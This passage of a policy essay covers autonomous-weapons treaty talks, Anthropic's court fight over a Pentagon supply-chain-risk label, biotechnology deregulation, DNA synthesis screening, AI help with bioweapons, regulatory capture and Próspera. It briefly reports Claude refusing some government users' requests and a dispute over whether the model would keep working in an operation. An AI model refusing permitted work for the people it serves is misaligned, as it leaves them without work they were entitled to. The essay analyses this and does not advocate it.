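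António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start them at a conference in Geneva in November. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the seven wanted to finish a treaty within a year, and more than 100 countries supported a new law. Russia objected. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference adopted a weaker mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

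The talks can continue until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically, ABC News reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, though the treaties probably still made those weapons less acceptable. A treaty without the main developers of autonomous weapons would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

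In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow point, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement provided for no inspections and did not limit conventional weapons. The Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump two years later included a broader but even vaguer call to keep AI in general under human control. The United States also launched a voluntary political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which dozens of countries endorsed but China did not.

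General AI laws do not help much either. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that companies or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it could apply if a police force later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a human rights treaty open to countries outside Europe, excludes national defence entirely. Europe therefore has stricter rules for software that sorts job applications than for software that helps select targets. These exemptions exist because EU countries keep primary responsibility for their own security, and the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its remit.

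### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

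In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave up most of the company's restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Hegseth's January memo then required every new AI contract to allow "any lawful use".

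On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

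Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do "safely and reliably". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers later described a narrower effect, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

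Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to bring two cases because the department made two formal designations under separate statutes. It sued in California over the designation under an older procurement law. It challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She found that Anthropic had no back door into the models the department used and no technical way to enforce its contract terms there. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that the department had continued to negotiate with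 Anthropic despite treating it as a potential saboteur. But she wrote that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough for the law to cover Anthropic.

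The majority also relied on Claude's refusals of requests from government users and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. But Lin found that in the main example of a refusal, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the dispute to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the official who handled the negotiations, said the episode had made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

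The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, whose definition is narrower. But they disagreed about the reason for the exclusion. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the government had excluded a supplier over a contract term it considered essential. On access, Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it considered the next version.

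Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that includes sabotage, should mean something deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly insists on its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by mid-November, so the exclusion remained in force.

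### A supplier's limits or a legislature's?

The Pentagon's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own conditions, officers would have to check several companies' terms before an operation, and a disagreement during it could get people killed. A company might also stop a lawful mission that voters and Congress support. These are good reasons to refuse Anthropic's contract, but they do not show that the company was a security threat.

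Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product will fail. An engine maker could refuse to guarantee an engine above a certain altitude, and nobody would think it strange. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare rested partly on this argument, though its restriction on surveillance was more of a moral and political judgement. Freedom of contract also matters, because if a company should be free to build what it likes, it should presumably be free to decline a sale. The Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, both joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

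But a supplier's limits protect the public poorly. They bind only that supplier, and it can drop them, as Anthropic did with most of its other limits during the negotiations. Hegseth had already pointed out that other suppliers would accept his terms.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives less protection than it seems to. No American statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the department itself issues the directive that governs them. So, within the general law of war, the department can change much of what it permits itself to do without changing the contract. More laws restrict domestic surveillance, but much of it may still be lawful because of gaps such as the one for purchased location data.

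Congress could fix this by putting the directive's main requirements into a statute. The law could require realistic testing, senior approval and reports to Congress, define the minimum human judgement for attacks on people, and allow short emergency waivers. Legislators could write these rules without predicting which weapons will work. The law would apply to every supplier and future secretary. It would also address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies, and suppliers would have less reason to write limits of their own.

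The September ruling may force Congress to act sooner. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, fewer suppliers will insist on limits, and the Pentagon will depend even more on its own directive.

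## Should biotechnology be deregulated?

Biotechnology generally has many more advance rules than AI. A company has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, while the Pentagon largely decides for itself when an autonomous weapon is ready to use. There are three separate debates about loosening biotechnology's rules: about medicines, about changing the genes of crops, animals and embryos, and about experiments that could start a pandemic. Someone can sensibly want looser rules in one area and tighter rules in another. The Trump administration, for example, opposes most special rules for AI but has banned federal money for the riskiest experiments on viruses and other biological agents.

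### The invisible graveyard

Since 1938 American companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress also made them prove that a drug worked. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from good drugs that never arrived than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

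Thalidomide is a poor argument for the 1962 law, because an FDA reviewer had already kept it off the American market under the old one. But the 1962 law probably doesn't explain the whole decline in new drugs, because they also became scarcer, though less sharply, in Britain, where the rules were looser. And when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved under the old law, between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of them ineffective.

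The economist Alex Tabarrok applies Bastiat's point about unseen losses to the FDA. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), he writes that people who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner lie in an "invisible graveyard". FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA has a reason to delay because approving a bad drug hurts the agency more than failing to approve a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that doctors and courts tend to notice a bad drug and correct the mistake, but there is no similar correction when the FDA wrongly rejects a good drug.

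Casey Mulligan's paper *Peltzman Revisited*, which Tabarrok discusses in a post of the same name, finds that fast approval of the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". People who can't get a vaccine use substitutes, many of them untested for safety. The vaccine example supports fast review more than no review, because the main American vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Governments saved time by paying for factories before the results came in.

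Mulligan also found that easier entry for generic drugs lowered prices but discouraged innovation, because drug inventors could expect lower profits. The benefit to consumers was larger than the loss from reduced innovation. Deregulation can therefore be worthwhile even when it reduces innovation, a point proponents seldom mention.

### When approval comes too easily

Victims of a bad drug can also go unnoticed. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so hardly any of these patients could know that the drug was responsible. A useless cancer drug is even harder to notice, because a patient who dies while taking it looks much like one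 whom a good drug failed to save.

Large trials exist because promising drugs often fail in them. BIO, an industry association, found that about four in ten drug programmes that entered the last stage of trials between 2011 and 2020 went no further.

The FDA already has a faster route for serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a company can sell a drug that improves an indirect measure, such as the size of a tumour, and test afterwards whether patients live longer or feel better. Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim reported in 2024 on 46 such approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. Only 20 had been shown in later trials to help patients live longer or feel better. Some of the other 26 may still help, but patients had been paying for them for at least five years without knowing whether they did.

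In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023, a long time to correct a mistake the regulator itself had recognised. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which seems a better remedy than ending such approvals.

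### How many bad drugs should a regulator approve?

Both sides can produce a graveyard, so it would help to compare the two errors on one scale. Early attempts met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policy experts, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. A more recent attempt comes from Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*

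In a typical trial, some patients take the drug and others a placebo. A useless drug can look effective by luck, so regulators normally set the threshold for success high enough that such a drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold also rejects more drugs that work.

The model chooses the size of the trial and the threshold that together cause the least expected harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, begin with a 50% chance that the drug works. Leaving aside harm during the trial, the expected harm per patient is:

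½ × (harm of a useless drug × chance of approving it) + ½ × (harm of the untreated disease × chance of rejecting a good drug)

The model measures harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A useless drug scores 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. The score for a disease combines its deaths and disability, given the treatments available in 2010. The model also counts the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug and the delay each extra volunteer causes. The table gives some of the results.

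| Disease | Severity | Best rate of false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

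The arithmetic behind the 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer is fairly persuasive, even though the figure sounds reckless. In an example with 100 candidate drugs, 50 of which work, each drug is given to 1,027 patients, who are compared with 1,027 others. At the usual 2.5% threshold, the regulator would approve about one useless drug and reject about ten good ones. At 27.9%, it would approve 14 useless drugs and reject fewer than one good one. For this disease, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07), so the looser threshold cuts the total harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths.

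FEE used the 2015 paper to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative". The model's results support that claim for 20 of the 25 diseases it covers, but its recommended threshold is stricter than 2.5% for the other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease. These diseases are very common, so the paper supports varying the standard as much as lowering it.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of drug candidates work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would fall to about 8.5%. The looser threshold could also lead companies to submit more useless drugs, since each would have a 28% chance of passing one trial and a 48% chance of passing at least one of two. The model leaves out the price of the drug and the chance that a patient gives up a better treatment to take it. These are reasons to adjust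 the numbers, but a single threshold for every disease is still hard to defend.

The FDA has moved slightly in this direction. In January 2026 it published draft guidance for drug and vaccine trials on Bayesian methods, which let a trial's analysis draw on earlier evidence, but it did not adopt a table of thresholds. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) suggests that companies want such guidance because they "just crave predictability", which is consistent with the research on regulatory uncertainty.

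### Drugs before the evidence

Right-to-try laws let some patients ask companies for experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. The federal law, which Trump signed in 2018, covers patients who have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests for a safe dose in a small group of people.

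The moral argument for letting dying patients take unapproved drugs is that they bear nearly all the risk, so an official needs a good reason to refuse. But before the 2018 Right to Try Act, the FDA already had a programme for such patients and approved about 99% of requests. Companies are usually the obstacle, because they may have little of the drug to spare and fear that a death will damage their application for approval. The Act doesn't oblige companies to supply the drug or insurers to pay for it, and few patients have used this route. It removes the FDA's advance review and, by protecting manufacturers from most lawsuits, much of the enforcement after the fact.

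Montana has gone much further. In 2023 it extended its right-to-try law to patients who aren't dying, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that sell experimental treatments. Here too, a drug needs only to have completed phase 1 trials. The clinics must spend 2% of their net profits on helping Montanans afford treatment. Some special jurisdictions abroad offer similar access.

The case for Montana's law is weaker than the case for the federal one, since a healthy person who wants to live longer has much more to lose than someone with months to live. According to BIO, only about 15% of drugs that get past phase 1 win approval, so most customers would be buying something that doesn't work or isn't safe enough. A company that can sell a drug after phase 1 also has less reason to pay for the trials that would show whether it works. The state could reduce this problem by requiring clinics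 to publish every patient's results.

Federal law limits what Montana can do. A company generally may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines for sale, so a clinic might have to make its treatments locally or hope that the FDA leaves it alone.

### The plant or the method

Rules on gene editing can be based on the product or on the process that made it. Plant breeders have used radiation since the 1920s to cause random mutations and then kept the useful ones. Gene editing can make the same changes deliberately. If an edited tomato plant has the same DNA as one bred using radiation, product-based rules treat them alike, but process-based rules may require years of tests for the edited plant.

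For small edits, regulating the product makes more sense than regulating the breeding method, because the plant is what people eat or what spreads into a field. But a plant isn't safe just because breeders could have produced it without editing. In 1970 growers withdrew the Lenape potato, a conventional variety, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. A consistent product rule would sometimes add tests for ordinary crops as well as drop them for edited ones.

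The United States adopted the product approach in principle in 1986, in a policy called the Coordinated Framework. The policy created no special law for biotechnology, so agencies use their existing powers. The Agriculture Department regulates plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency covers pesticides, and the FDA covers food and drugs. In practice the method still mattered, because the Agriculture Department reviewed many engineered plants on the grounds that their developers had used a plant pest, often a bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. A developer who made the same plant without the bacterium could avoid the review.

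In 2020 the department exempted plants with certain small changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and let developers decide whether their plants qualified. On 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California vacated the whole rule because the department had not properly justified the exemptions. The judge did not find that the exempt plants were dangerous. The department went back to its old rules, including those on plant pests. The case shows that an agency must justify deregulation, and that companies relying on a poorly explained exemption may lose it.

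The FDA regulates an intentional change to an animal's genome as a new animal drug. The developer of a fast-growing salmon approached the agency in the 1990s and got approval in 2015. The FDA has since eased its rules for low-risk changes, and in April 2025 it approved pigs edited to resist a costly disease. A twenty-year wait is hard to justify for a salmon raised in tanks on land, though a fish that could escape and breed in the sea would deserve more caution.

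Europe chose the process approach. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under its strict law on genetically modified organisms, while older kinds of mutation breeding remain exempt. An American court has since moved towards stricter regulation, but in December 2025 the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a law for "new genomic techniques" that would reverse much of the 2018 ruling. Plants with limited changes that could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding would be exempt from most of the strict rules, and only their seeds, not the food, would need a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the strict rules, so regulation would also depend on what a plant is for.

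### Edited embryos

A change to a human embryo may pass to that person's descendants, whereas an edited crop can be taken off the market. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, although there were safer ways to protect them. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

The United States has no criminal ban on the birth of a baby from a gene-edited embryo, but since December 2015 Congress has blocked clinical trials through a rider to its annual spending laws. A trial may normally begin 30 days after a company applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Private laboratories can still edit embryos for research, although another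 rider denies federal money to research that destroys them.

Supporters of embryo editing want to prevent inherited diseases. Most couples at risk can already do this by having a clinic select an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, for example, only about a quarter of their embryos will have the disease. Editing would matter most to the few couples whose embryos would all be affected. But the editing tool may change the wrong part of the genome or miss some cells, and doctors might not discover the damage until years after the birth.

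The present risks probably justify keeping edited embryos out of clinics, but the rider is a bad way to do it because it stops the FDA from examining evidence that the risks have fallen. It also blocks a related technique that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. Britain legalised this technique in 2015 and licenses each case separately. In July 2025 doctors there reported that eight babies had been born using it. In this case, Britain's licensing system allowed more freedom than the American system, which offers no way to apply for a licence.

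### Experiments that could start a pandemic

Gain-of-function research makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous, usually to learn how it might change in nature. It is dual-use research, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm. Supporters argue that it helps scientists recognise threats early and prepare vaccines. They also worry that broad restrictions will drive scientists abroad and discourage harmless work.

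Opponents point out that an accident could kill people all over the world who never agreed to the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on dangerous flu viruses in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories, replied that with its precautions an infection would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies a pandemic every 10,000 years, which is more than three million times as often as Fouchier expected a single infection. His figure is right only if every safeguard works almost exactly as planned, which is hard to believe of any human institution.

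On 5 May 2025 Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House said laboratory accidents had probably caused COVID-19, a claim that scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute. Universities had already prepared for a stricter Biden policy that was due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order.

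The replacement policy arrived almost 11 months late, on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that would, for instance, make an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if this could seriously harm society. A single federal panel must review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work qualifies, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of those who say it doesn't. Scientists or institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

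Earlier policies relied on a list of pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the likely consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This approach covers agents nobody thought to list, but makes it harder to predict which experiments the policy covers. A scientist must judge whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood". With five years of funding at stake, some scientists will avoid useful experiments that the panel would have approved.

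The larger gap is privately funded research, which could start a pandemic just as severe as federally funded research could. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. A university that takes federal funds must report dangerous work paid for by private donors, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. Separate laws still apply to anyone who holds certain listed pathogens. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new statute.

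### DNA made to order

Biologists usually order DNA from a company, which makes the sequence they specify and mails it to them. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Screening means checking whether each order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer is a real researcher.

For years American suppliers screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from government guidance in 2010 to a funding condition under Biden, which Trump's May 2025 executive order put in doubt. Abiri lists order screening among the safeguards that deregulation would dismantle. He was partly right, because the rules remained uncertain for 18 months. The Trump administration then issued a stricter policy than Biden's.

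Under the US policy of 5 November 2026, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, the machines may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. Under the 2024 rules suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, whereas the National Institute of Standards and Technology will now test the screeners. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

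Again, it does not cover private buyers. Many suppliers will probably screen everybody, because running two systems is awkward. But a supplier with only private customers can avoid the cost of screening and charge less than competitors that screen. A person planning an attack would presumably choose that supplier.

Two bipartisan bills would close this gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill on 29 January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States, including foreign firms. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would test suppliers by placing fake suspicious orders. Companies could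 face penalties of up to $750,000. Universities with good records could get faster checks, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the session that starts in January 2027.

Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make DNA in signing an open letter for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The free-market American Enterprise Institute also backs it in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

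Industry support is also a reason to look for regulatory capture, which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists among the risks. Established suppliers already screen, so a law would mostly raise their rivals' costs. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry of independent screeners, which would let small suppliers buy screening instead of building their own. She also thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. On balance, mandatory screening looks like one of the easiest advance rules to justify, because it delays most customers very little and guards against harm that could be enormous and permanent.

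### What AI changes

The evidence on how much AI helps people make biological weapons is mixed. In April 2025 researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and their colleagues tested AI models on practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 got 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The next month Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

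Laboratory work also takes manual skill. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in early 2026, 153 novices attempted standard laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps. The trial is better evidence about novices than a written test, but it used models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable, so the finding that AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks will go out of date sooner than findings that AI does help.

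Specialised biological design tools propose new proteins or stretches of DNA, and mainly help people who already have training. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in Science that screening software had missed some harmful proteins redesigned by AI. The team worked with the software's makers on updates, which caught most of them. The same design tools also help scientists develop medicines, so banning them would seriously set back that work.

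Current rules barely cover these tools. The July research policy exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", though it does cover plans to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials are to monitor the technology without banning its use. Most biological models use far too little computation to fall under California's and New York's frontier-model laws. Biden's cancelled order had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

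A Congressional Research Service report, summarised by Legis1, discusses nine bills on AI and biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) treats general AI models, biological data, specialised tools and DNA orders as separate subjects for policy. That seems sensible, because licensing every protein-design program would burden thousands of ordinary researchers, while checking only the few most powerful programs before release would not. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so leaving most of the software unregulated is reasonable if DNA suppliers check their orders. American federal law does not yet require all of them to do so.

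## Who holds power when legislatures step back?

The White House made its 2026 rules on biological research without a vote in Congress, as it did most of its AI policy. Critics of deregulation object that voters have little say in policy made this way. Supporters of deregulation make a similar complaint about regulation, because unelected officials write most of the detailed rules.

### Regulators and the firms they regulate

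Congress usually passes a broad law and leaves the details to an agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and many supporters of deregulation welcomed this as a way to return power to Congress. The ruling also gave more power to unelected federal judges. Agencies answer to the public in some ways. They normally have to publish a draft rule, consider comments on it and defend the final version in court. But a company with money at stake is far more likely than an ordinary voter to read the draft.

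In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler built a theory of regulatory capture on that difference. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors, which costs 10 million customers $5 each and earns five established firms $8 million each. The customers lose $50 million and the firms gain only $40 million, but each firm has enough at stake to spend $1 million on lobbying, and no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5. Stigler noted that the American airline regulator had not let in any new major airlines since 1938. Congress largely ended that system in 1978, so removing advance rules can take power away from established companies.

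The same arithmetic applies when firms want to remove a rule. If a safety rule costs five firms $8 million each and saves 10 million people $5 each, the firms have a strong reason to attack it and hardly anyone has a reason to defend it. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this "corrosive capture". An industry's support for or opposition to a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good. Looking at who would gain from each provision is more useful. A licence that only the largest developers could afford would protect them from competition. They would also gain from a law that shielded them from lawsuits in return for publishing reports, at the expense of the people they harmed.

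### Consent by moving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, campaign or vote, which he called voice. Reason's *Balaji Srinivasan* describes a 2013 talk in which Srinivasan applied the distinction to reform, saying that people can remake a system from within or leave and build something that might one day replace it.

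Supporters think being free to leave a city gives a better kind of consent than voting does. A voter on the losing side has to obey a law they opposed, whereas someone who chooses a city and signs its contract has agreed to its rules. Cities that compete for residents also have a reason to govern well.

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, made a gloomier argument in his 2009 Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian*. He wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible". He thought free-market ideas were too unpopular to win elections and hoped to escape politics through the internet, outer space and settlements at sea. He also blamed the growth in welfare recipients and women's right to vote for making "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron. After an outcry, he added that nobody should lose the vote, but said he had "little hope that voting will make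 things better".

Thiel objects that politics interferes with people's lives without their consent. It does, but a company that releases a dangerous product can do the same, and its victims may have had no vote on the matter.

Srinivasan's alternative is the network state, an online community that eventually acquires land and diplomatic recognition. The Network State's *On Network States* lists the features of such a state, including "a recognized founder", a cryptocurrency and "a consensual government limited by a social smart contract", roughly an agreement that software enforces. The definition requires a founder but does not mention elections. The main recourse for members who disliked the founder's decisions would be to leave.

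### Próspera

The best-known attempt to build such a place is Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a pleading by the American company that created the zone, describes plans to make money from developing land and selling residents "governance-as-a-service". The zone had its own regulations, low taxes and a legal system based on common law. The company raised more than $166 million. Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* (2026), the founder's account, reports 2,399 residents under its residency agreements in March 2026.

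The zone's legal basis has been disputed from the start. Honduras's Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow autonomous zones, and the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. In December Congress removed four judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it passed a similar scheme, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a left-wing account hostile to the zones. The company replies that the court later upheld the new framework three times, but those rulings are less reassuring because they came after Congress had removed the judges who opposed the old one.

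In 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the main law on them in April 2022 but never finished removing them from the constitution. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional (Reuters, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024), and it applied the ruling retroactively. The company accuses Castro's government of having stacked the court, and the government likewise blames political interference for the rulings the company relies on.

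The company says that Honduras had promised not to change the rules. The law on the zones guaranteed investors' rights for at least ten years after any repeal. An investment treaty with Kuwait then guaranteed them for 50 years, and the company argues that other clauses extended this period to American investors. Investors have good reason to want such a promise, since few would build a port if the next government could cancel the project. But Honduras elects a Congress every four years, so a 50-year promise would let one Congress bind about twelve later ones.

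The company did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. In December 2022 it brought a claim under a regional trade treaty, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. The claim went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* put it at up to $10.775 billion, and people still quote similar figures. In its October 2025 pleading, the company seeks much less. It wants Honduras either to restore its rights and pay for losses so far, or to pay $1.63 billion. That sum is the difference between the $1.69 billion the company's experts think the business would have been worth and its actual value of $63.7 million.

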